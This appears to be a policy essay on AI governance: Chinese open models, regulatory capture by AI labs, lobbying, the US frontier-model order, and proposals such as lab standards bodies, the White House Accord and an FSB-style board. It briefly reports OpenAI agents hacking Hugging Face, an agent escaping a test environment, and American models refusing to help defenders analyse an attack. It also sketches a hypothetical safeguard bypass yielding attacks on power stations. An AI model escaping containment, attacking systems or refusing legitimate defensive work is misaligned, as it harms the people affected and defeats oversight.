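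The Trump administration has so far discussed a milder measure, making companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb responded that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Disclosure would at least help with the problem the chairmen describe best, that nobody knows where the models are. It would do little about price, the main reason companies choose them. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Their complaint about costs is reasonable, whatever their motives.

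### Do open weights spread power?

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, tells the best-known story in defence of open models. When OpenAI's agents hacked his company in July, his staff asked leading American models to help analyse the attack. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Delangue told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

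Delangue's company depends on open models, so he would be expected to defend them. The incident still shows a drawback of relying on filters that someone else sets. It is a weaker argument for publishing every model, because vetted access to a less guarded closed model, like the access Anthropic gives its Glasswing partners, would have solved the same problem. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware crew can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't, so giving both the same tool may favour the crew.

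Delangue is more convincing about control. If Washington bars foreigners from American models again, a French hospital can keep using Qwen, whether it has its own copy or rents the model from a French cloud company, and Alibaba can't cut it off in either case. Small users gain less independence than the word "open" suggests, because the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster notes. Most of these users will rent from a host, but they can choose one that the developer doesn't control, whereas a closed lab keeps control of its model on every cloud service that sells it.

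Open weights do much less to spread the ability to build the next model. That still takes chips, staff and a lot of money, and companies like Airbnb and DoorDash contribute none of these to the labs whose models they download. The House report says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. It adds that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

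If that support ended, or Beijing decided to keep the best models at home, existing copies would still work but would fall further behind newer models. A power company that defends its network with today's best open model is already relying on one that is six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Without new releases, that gap would grow to at least 20 months by the end of 2027. Someone outside China could take over publishing good models, but would need a reason to pay for them.

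## Do the laboratories bend the rules in their own favour?

Any rule on publishing model weights would help some labs at the expense of others. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so limits on open weights would weaken their cheapest competitors, while Alibaba and Mistral would lose a way of winning users. Every lab in the talks has such an interest, but governments invite them anyway because officials may write rules that don't work without their help.

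### The case for letting them in

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), published before the first AI summit, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued that outside China a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who can use them, and that only those companies understand most of what they have built. An agreement between governments alone would leave out the organisations that would have to carry it out. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore wanted AI companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. They also wanted seats for scientists, trade unions and civil society.

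Bremmer and Suleyman argue that governments gave earlier technology companies so much freedom that the companies overstepped, and that governments then reacted harshly. They think this helped neither the companies nor the public, and that companies that take part from the start might get used to cooperating. They also proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, that would deal directly with the largest AI companies. Canada's September 2026 proposal for a "technology stability board" closely resembles it.

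The essay does argue that companies should not have the rights of states or a say in everything, and that governments should keep a final veto and guard against regulatory capture, the bending of public rules in favour of the firms they are meant to govern. But Bremmer and Suleyman also write that "governments neither understand nor control AI", and they don't explain how a government in that position would know when to use its veto. Suleyman also had an interest in the proposal, since he led Inflection AI, a company that would have gained a seat.

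They expected private companies to determine AI's course for some years, whatever the US government did. The June 2026 order against Anthropic counts against that prediction, but it supports their practical argument for consulting labs. The order barred foreigners from a service, but Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. An Anthropic engineer could have explained this to the Commerce Department in a five-minute phone call.

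Such a phone call would not have required a seat at a summit. A government can ask a lab whether a rule is workable without letting it decide what the rule is for. In practice, officials who lack expertise find it hard to keep the two separate. In a policy brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. Without enough specialists, officials need the labs' advice and have difficulty noticing when it is self-serving.

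### Three kinds of business power

In *Business Power in Global Governance* (2007), the political scientist Doris Fuchs distinguished three kinds of power that companies use to influence rules. Instrumental power is direct influence on officials, for example through lobbying or donations. Structural power comes from a government's need for a company's investment and cooperation. Discursive power is the ability to shape what people see as the problem, and so which solutions seem sensible.

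Of the ways laboratories might influence the rules, lobbying is the best documented. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), though it also lobbies on many issues other than AI.

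These sums are tiny for companies that spend billions on chips, and they are a better measure of how much the companies care about the rules than of how often they get their way. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, with export controls among its main subjects. In the last month of that quarter, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's two best models.

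Structural power is harder to observe, because a government may soften a rule before any company asks. India was seeking investment from the labs in the same week it announced its mild New Delhi commitments. The EU has a different conflict of interest. The Commission enforces the AI Act against Anthropic, while the EU's cybersecurity agency uses Mythos on terms that Anthropic can change. There is no public evidence that this has made the Commission more lenient, but an official who wanted to fine Anthropic would have to consider the agency's access to Mythos.

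On the power to shape debate, Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) warns that large technology firms have become "impartial experts" by default, which sidelines critics in government consultations. The Seoul summit may be an example, since the safety frameworks that companies promised there closely resemble the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in 2023. This format left each company to decide how much risk was too much, though it may simply have been the best available.

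### What researchers have counted

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest because of industry influence. By this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good rule, or when it lobbies for a bad rule and fails.

AI policy experts gave 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

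| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
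| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or famous people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The list may have prompted some of these answers, and the numbers reflect opinions rather than incidents. Still, they suggest that much of what worried the experts would not show up in lobbying budgets. One expert said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

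Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, but in early 2024 there were hardly any American rules on general-purpose AI to capture. The experts mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. In public debate, people more often worry that big firms want strict rules to keep out small ones.

In a newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 press articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and attempts to get around existing law. The count shows how widespread these tactics are in press coverage, but not how often they changed a negotiated text. Regulation does sometimes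 stifle innovation, and many people sincerely believe that it can.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the more specific suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence nobody else can match. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information related to AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

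This is good evidence that companies don't dominate the written record through the volume of their citations. It tells us less about their influence, because a company that can get a meeting at the White House has little need to cite sources. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has big advantages in lobbying, media coverage and congressional testimony. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so some firms may leave the detailed arguments to them.

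### From 90 days to 30

The best-documented test of the labs' influence is the American executive order on frontier models. The draft of May 2026 would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

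David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, phoned President Trump that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) summarises press accounts that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop their own models, made similar calls. Sacks feared that voluntary checks would turn into a licensing system and that a later government could make them compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the order.

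Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models* reports that it was largely the same as the draft, except that the maximum period was now 30 days. Technology companies had pushed for 14 days, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*, an AFP report. If the reported figures are right, the companies got 60 days of the 76-day cut they wanted.

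It is less certain that lobbying caused the change. In Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a source said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the callers were asking for something he already wanted. But the companies' views probably did affect the final number. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome, and that Trump approved 30 because he felt there was enough "industry buy-in". The scheme was voluntary, so the White House needed some agreement from the labs.

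It is harder to judge whether the shorter period hurt the public. A lab that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein also note that companies recently released six models in three months, which might have been too many for the government's testers to review. But early access was meant to help find and repair software flaws, and hospitals and power companies often need more than a month for that. The administration has not published any analysis showing that 30 days is enough.

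The number of days also matters less than it seems, because taking part was voluntary in both versions. The leaked draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, so the labs had their biggest advantage before Sacks made his call. The public record doesn't show whether any company asked for it or the administration wanted it anyway. Republican voters seem to have wanted stricter rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republicans, 79% favoured government testing of models before release, and 87% favoured a power to block those that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules and may have worded the questions to encourage support, but the majorities are large.

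The companies that objected to the order gained little lasting benefit from the delay. On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a government without an orderly process would respond to an AI scare with whatever it could improvise. Seventeen days later, Anthropic received the export-control letter. Trump had signed the order by then, but officials had not yet designed the framework.

### An exemption for open models in Europe

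Mistral's campaign over the AI Act is the most familiar European example, and two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed raised it independently. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had criticised the technology industry, helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the Act. Another expert said companies had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

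The final Act gives them part of this by exempting developers of open models from having to document those models for regulators and business customers, though not from the duties on copyright and training data. Models that pose systemic risk get no exemption, so the provision helps Mistral with its smaller open models but not with an open model at the frontier or any closed one.

Researchers and non-profit developers also wanted relief for open models, for reasons unrelated to Mistral's profits. The exemption is therefore weak evidence of capture, though Mistral's access to French officials probably helped its case. The companies had plenty of access in Brussels too. An expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

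Pressure on the Act continued after it became law. Birhane and colleagues note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, first called for "simplification" of EU rules and then, in October 2025, openly advocated deregulation. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026, as the Act had provided, so the labs have not escaped their duties under it altogether.

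### Do testing duties keep small firms out?

In the classic account of regulatory capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation because it protects them from new competitors. The R Street Institute adds the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" model, in which a business that profits from a restriction is allied with campaigners who want it for moral reasons. In AI, the campaigners would be people who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be labs that already have large safety teams and want their rivals to need them too.

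Al Majalla makes this argument about the labs' requests at Evian, pointing out that large companies can afford tests, audits and legal advice more easily than small ones. That is true of nearly every regulation, and the article gives no figures. METR's study of Anthropic allows a rough estimate. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. At $500,000 a year per person, the labour would have cost less than $300,000. This leaves out Anthropic's own staff time and the free use of its models, and a full set of safety tests would cost more. But testing would have to be many times more expensive to be as big an obstacle to building a frontier model as the cost of chips.

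One expert in the 2024 interviews made the same point, saying that barriers to entry don't apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Only three of the 17 interviews covered the use of AI policy to affect competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator, and evidence that technology companies lobby for rules to keep competitors out would help its case, but it concedes that they have rarely done so.

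The AI Act reserves its testing duties for the strongest models, so a start-up that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model will rarely face them. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to include small models, the objection that the rules favour large laboratories would be much stronger. Delay can hurt a small developer more than testing does. Google can wait 30 days to release a model because it has many other products to sell, while a company with a single product and six months of cash may struggle.

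Some rules favour one way of doing business, whatever the size of the company. A law that required developers to monitor users and be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban open weights, even for a company as rich as Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic already use account checks and misuse filters. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

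Restricted release can also distort competition among a lab's customers. As early Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos months before smaller security companies had anything comparable. Frazier and Rozenshtein raise a similar objection to the American order, which lets officials help select the "trusted partners" who get new models early. They think the security benefit outweighs the harm to competition. Even so, selective early access is a more immediate threat to small firms than the price of a safety test, since they cannot buy a place on the list.

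### Labs against labs

OpenAI and Anthropic clashed with the heads of Meta and xAI over the American order. OpenAI was meanwhile pushing for state AI rules with the White House's approval, according to Semafor, although an earlier executive order had threatened states that passed unwelcome ones. At Evian, Mistral's chief executive was wary of the American-led standards that the three largest labs wanted.

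These disagreements make it misleading to talk about "the industry" capturing a government, but particular companies could still do so. When labs disagree, officials can side with the one that has better access to them and truthfully say that industry supported the decision. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so public positions are an imperfect guide to what companies want.

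The June shutdown is the strongest evidence against capture. A government under Anthropic's control would not have shut down the company's newest products over its objections. A rival lab may have benefited, but there is no public evidence that one asked for the order, and OpenAI had to accept limits on its own model two weeks later. The administration looks easy to influence but hard to control. A few phone calls were enough to stop a ceremony in May, but Anthropic's lobbying did not prevent the letter in June.

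### Who was missing

People outside the large companies had much less access to those making the American decision. Musk and Zuckerberg could call the president, while Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters, who wanted mandatory testing, wrote him an open letter. Officials had briefed the leading AI companies on the draft, but the public learned its contents from a leak.

An ordinary federal regulation would have gone through public consultation, in which the agency must consider the comments it receives. Neither the executive order nor the letter to Anthropic went through this process. Tran and colleagues found that universities and civil society supplied more evidence than businesses in such consultations. Consultation has its own gaps, however. The researchers left out more than 10,000 short comments, about four-fifths of them from individuals, because such comments seldom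 contain much that an agency can use.

France did more than the White House to include smaller companies, but every company at the Evian lunch developed AI, so nobody there represented the hospitals and small software firms that would lose access to a model in another shutdown. The Policy Center for the New South names eleven executives among the key participants, but nobody from a trade union, a consumer group or a university. Trade unions and universities might have raised job losses or independent research, which labs have less reason to put first.

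Most countries were missing too. The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined outreach sessions at Evian and some of the wider discussions, but no African or Latin American company was at the AI lunch. Every country can attend the UN's Global Dialogue, but the United States sent only working-level officials to it. A government that had no part in writing an American-led standard has little reason to follow it, especially if it can download a Chinese model instead. The G7 therefore has a practical as well as a democratic reason to consult these countries.

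## Which arrangements would make public rules less dependent on the firms?

In the autumn of 2026, companies and governments proposed several ways to share decisions about frontier models more widely. This section compares them using an imaginary case. An American lab plans to open a new hosted model to the public in two weeks. An outside tester finds a way to bypass the safeguards and make the model write working attacks on power station control systems. Canada wants the model for the engineers who defend its grid. Somebody has to decide whether the launch goes ahead and whether Canada gets an account.

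The lab currently decides both unless the US government intervenes, which it can do within hours using whatever information it has. Governments would depend less on labs if they had better information about models, infrastructure that no foreign company or state could switch off, or the ability to build and repair such models themselves. Nearly all the proposals deal with information.

### A standards body run by the labs

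Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, Chris Lehane said OpenAI had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, but American regulators were already signalling scepticism about giving AI companies one, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports.

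Competition law generally lets rivals write technical standards together. It is much stricter about agreements between rivals to withhold a product, because cartels make such agreements too. The three labs could probably publish a common test of a model's ability to write attacks, but they would take a legal risk if they agreed to keep any model that failed it off the market.

In the imaginary case, a body made up of labs might understand the problem faster than anyone else. Engineers at the two rival labs could try the trick on their own models the same day and compare fixes. But the lab would still decide on its own launch, and Canada would hear about the weakness only if the members chose to tell it. The members would also pay for the testing, and any of them could leave. Labs would know more about one another's problems, but governments would depend on them for information about as much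 as before, and might depend on them more if ministers decided that the industry's testers made their own unnecessary.

Self-regulation has a fairly good record in American nuclear power. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and its inspectors visit and grade every plant. But the institute is backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut plants down. The institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission learned that operators there were sleeping on duty and shut the plant. A similar body for AI labs would have no such regulator to back it, apart from the Commerce Department and its export-control letters.

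### The White House Accord

President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page text. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

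Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. It created no legal duties, though the text allows that legislation may eventually make sense. On 3 December the White House published dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could therefore hire an auditor on time and still launch new models before the first report.

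Suppose the tester in the imaginary case is that auditor. The finding goes to the lab's internal team and the board committee, which could meet the same evening and postpone the launch. Directors who fear lawsuits might well vote to postpone. But the published commitments don't require anyone to tell the Commerce Department, let alone the Canadian government, and the people deciding work for a company that loses money while the launch is delayed.

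The lab also chooses and pays the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the worst risks, and still keep its promise. If the lab disputed a serious finding, the auditor would have to resist pressure to soften it. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the objection is sound. Financial auditing has already faced the same problem.

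Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed the following year, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits, and the accord uses the same payment arrangement without the rules that make it tolerable.

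Anthropic has promised more than the accord asks. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as the share of Anthropic's research done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. This is far better than an annual visit, but Anthropic can change its plan. METR's experience also shows that an evaluator can see much at Anthropic that it is not allowed to publish.

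The accord does not help Canada get its account. The American government did discuss foreign access with the labs over the summer. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the standards under negotiation in July would set benchmarks and timelines for releases and clarify who gets access at home and abroad. Officials completed the framework a month later, but Canada has no public text in which to check for such terms.

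### Agreed limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how capable it becomes relative to people.

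OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful labs don't fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that a lab will sometimes stop voluntarily, but it followed an embarrassing incident, and a limit would have to stop labs that have had no such warning.

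A limit on capability requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. Before a lab teaches a model to follow instructions, it trains the model to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. Researchers then give the model new text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model might have a perplexity of 7. The limit would be a minimum perplexity, which labs would promise not to go below until they could monitor and understand their models well enough.

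Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. The post quotes a METR researcher who was unsure that perplexity was exactly right but thought it much better than counting computing power, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of a model's capability, because labs later add a great deal through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Labs can also game it easily. And a lab that reached the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning,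 which loss doesn't measure.

That last drawback looks the most serious for the imaginary case, because skill at attacking power stations probably depends a lot on reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to convert their scores to a common unit, and they would need test text that no model had seen in training. A public institute could keep that text secret and run the raw models on it, so governments would not have to rely on the labs' own figures.

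The limit would affect the lab months before the planned launch, when it was deciding what to train. By the time the tester found the trick, the lab would already have decided that the model was within the limit or that its safeguards were good enough to justify exceeding it. The finding might prove the lab wrong, but Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a lab broke the rules. The proposal does not address Canada's request.

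In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt common limits individually. That might be easier to defend under competition law than a formal agreement among rivals, but it would not cover labs that chose not to adopt the limits. Chinese open models are only months behind at hacking, so a limit that only American labs observed might not hold back frontier capabilities for long, unless Chinese labs depend heavily on copying American models.

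The published curves have already made governments slightly less dependent on labs for information. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and regulators can now read the same figures without requesting them.

### A Financial Stability Board for AI

Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018, has suggested a body modelled on it. G20 leaders set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from two dozen economies and the EU, with a small secretariat in Basel. Members agree on standards by consensus, and no treaty obliges them to comply. They review one another's progress, and each November the FSB publishes a list of the roughly 30 banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. National regulators then make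 those banks hold extra capital.

Canada's proposed "technology stability board" would evaluate AI models before release. The Financial Stability Board, on which it is based, does not examine a bank's products or approve them before sale, so the new board would need powers and staff that the Financial Stability Board lacks.

The collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023 shows that the home country decides what to do when a bank on the list is in trouble. Swiss officials arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend, setting aside the resolution plan they had prepared under the FSB's standards. The FSB published its lessons from the collapse that October. However, each bank on the list has a crisis management group, where regulators from its home country and the main foreign countries where it operates share information in confidence and prepare together, so foreign regulators already know whom to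 call in a crisis.

A group of this kind for each frontier lab would help Canada. American officials would still decide about the launch, but the people defending Canada's grid could learn of the trick within a day, and the Canadian government could object before the US government closed the model to foreigners. Governments would pay for the staff, perhaps by charging the labs fees, as many financial regulators charge the firms they oversee.

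The comparison with the FSB fails because regulators have more legal power over banks than over AI labs. A bank regulator can demand a bank's books and send in examiners, so FSB members have information of their own to share. No US public law gives an agency the same rights over a lab. Bank regulators also have some power over a foreign bank's local branch, which needs their licence and keeps assets in their country, but a lab can serve Canada from a data centre in Texas. If the lab refused to cooperate, a board without inspection laws could only complain. The board would make countries less dependent on labs for information if their regulators had some to share, but it would not reduce their dependence for infrastructure or capability.

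### An atomic agency for AI

In OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. They also called for "strong public oversight" of decisions about the most powerful systems and admitted that they did not yet know how to design it.

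Unlike the FSB, the IAEA, which opened in 1957, has inspectors with rights under international law. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. If their findings don't match the declaration, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration in 1992 and the board reported the country the following year, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

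An AI agency could count chips and read electricity meters, because a frontier data centre is hard to hide. These checks would show that somebody was training a large model, but not what the model could do. Inspectors also couldn't track a model by weight, as they can nuclear material, because copying a file leaves the original intact. To judge the tester's technique, they would have to run the model themselves, which goes beyond what nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA also leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators.

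The exemptions are a bigger problem than the technology. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, let the agency inspect only the civilian sites they offer. If an AI treaty gave its leading powers the same privilege, it would exempt the countries with nearly all the frontier labs. The United States would also have to support such a treaty, but at the Indian summit in February its delegation rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

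An agency also could not be set up in time for the launch. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work took effect in 1970. An AI version could be set up faster if both superpowers backed it, but it would still take years.

The IAEA does have one scheme that is directly relevant to Canada's request, a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that could power a large city for about three years. A country that loses its normal supply for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it meets the agency's conditions. Governments could copy this by having a neutral body hold a frontier model's weights on its own computers, for hospitals and power companies that had lost their usual service. This is the only idea here that would reduce dependence on the labs for infrastructure. But unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a model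 for hacking or defence is out of date within a year, so the labs would have to keep supplying new ones. They would also have to trust the body to keep their most valuable property secure.

### Joint testing by Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have started with a smaller arrangement, an October 2026 partnership that renews one from 2024 and links AISI with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to the Cabinet Office, the two governments will share information and work on compatible security standards that both could recognise. They have not yet committed to joint evaluations.

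If AISI already had the model in the imaginary case, its staff could test the trick within days and send the result to Ottawa through intelligence channels. Taxpayers fund these testers, so unlike commercial auditors, they don't lose a customer when they report a problem. They could lose access, though, because neither government described a legal right to it. The lab would still decide whether to postpone the launch. If it kept AISI out, on its own or at the White House's request, the two institutes couldn't test the model until its public release.

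If countries recognised each other's standards, a lab might not have to prove the same thing twice, and Canada might not have to hire a second team of scarce specialists. But countries also need powers of their own in case that trust fails, as aviation shows. Most countries used to rely on the American regulator's judgement of Boeing's aircraft. After a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China, Britain and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did, which they could do because they control their own airspace. Canada could similarly forbid its hospitals to use an unsafe model, but that power would not help it obtain a model that Washington or the lab won't supply.

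The partnership therefore makes Canada less dependent on labs for information, as long as Britain has information to share, and makes both countries slightly better at testing models. They remain just as dependent on others for the models and for most of the computers that run them.

### Britain's year as G20 host

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker for the global AI deal he wants from the G20. On 30 November the prime minister told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this a core principle. Burnham read from a letter that AISI had sent the day before. The institute warns, in the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026),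 that companies now use AI to build their next models and that nobody knows how far this will go.

The proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain also plans cybersecurity reviews and legislation of its own.

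A compact like this would include China, an advantage over everything the G7 or the labs have discussed. If Beijing agreed to independent checks before Chinese labs published model weights, other governments might get their only chance to learn about a dangerous open model while someone could still stop its release.

Three months earlier, the G20's ministers had taken a different approach. Their text of 2 September, which the G20 Research Group published as *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity, industry and small businesses. That week all the members, including China and Russia, also endorsed the American-backed Carolina Principles, which encourage governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and work closely with companies to evaluate new technology. The principles aren't binding, and leaders were due to consider them at their December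 summit in Florida. Together with Washington's stance on sovereignty, the principles leave Burnham little room to propose an international inspectorate.

He could still achieve a good deal within those limits. National institutes can perform independent checks without a new agency, and a country can insist on them without giving up sovereignty. But each government would decide how to apply the compact to its own labs. In the hypothetical American launch, the US government would decide, or the lab itself if Congress hadn't acted. Canada would learn of the trick through an incident report if the final text covered weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. Leaders won't meet in Manchester until November 2027, when the model in the example will be long out of date. A British law might come sooner, and it would bind any lab that wanted to sell in Britain.

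### Filling the gaps

| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | Who sees the model first | Who pays the testers | Whom it binds | If a lab refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' standards body | The lab | Testers the lab admits | The labs | Members, by choice | It stays outside |
| White House Accord | The lab and its board | The auditor it hires | The lab | Six companies, morally | No stated penalty |
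| Agreed capability limits | The lab | Not settled | Not settled | Labs that adopt them | No stated penalty |
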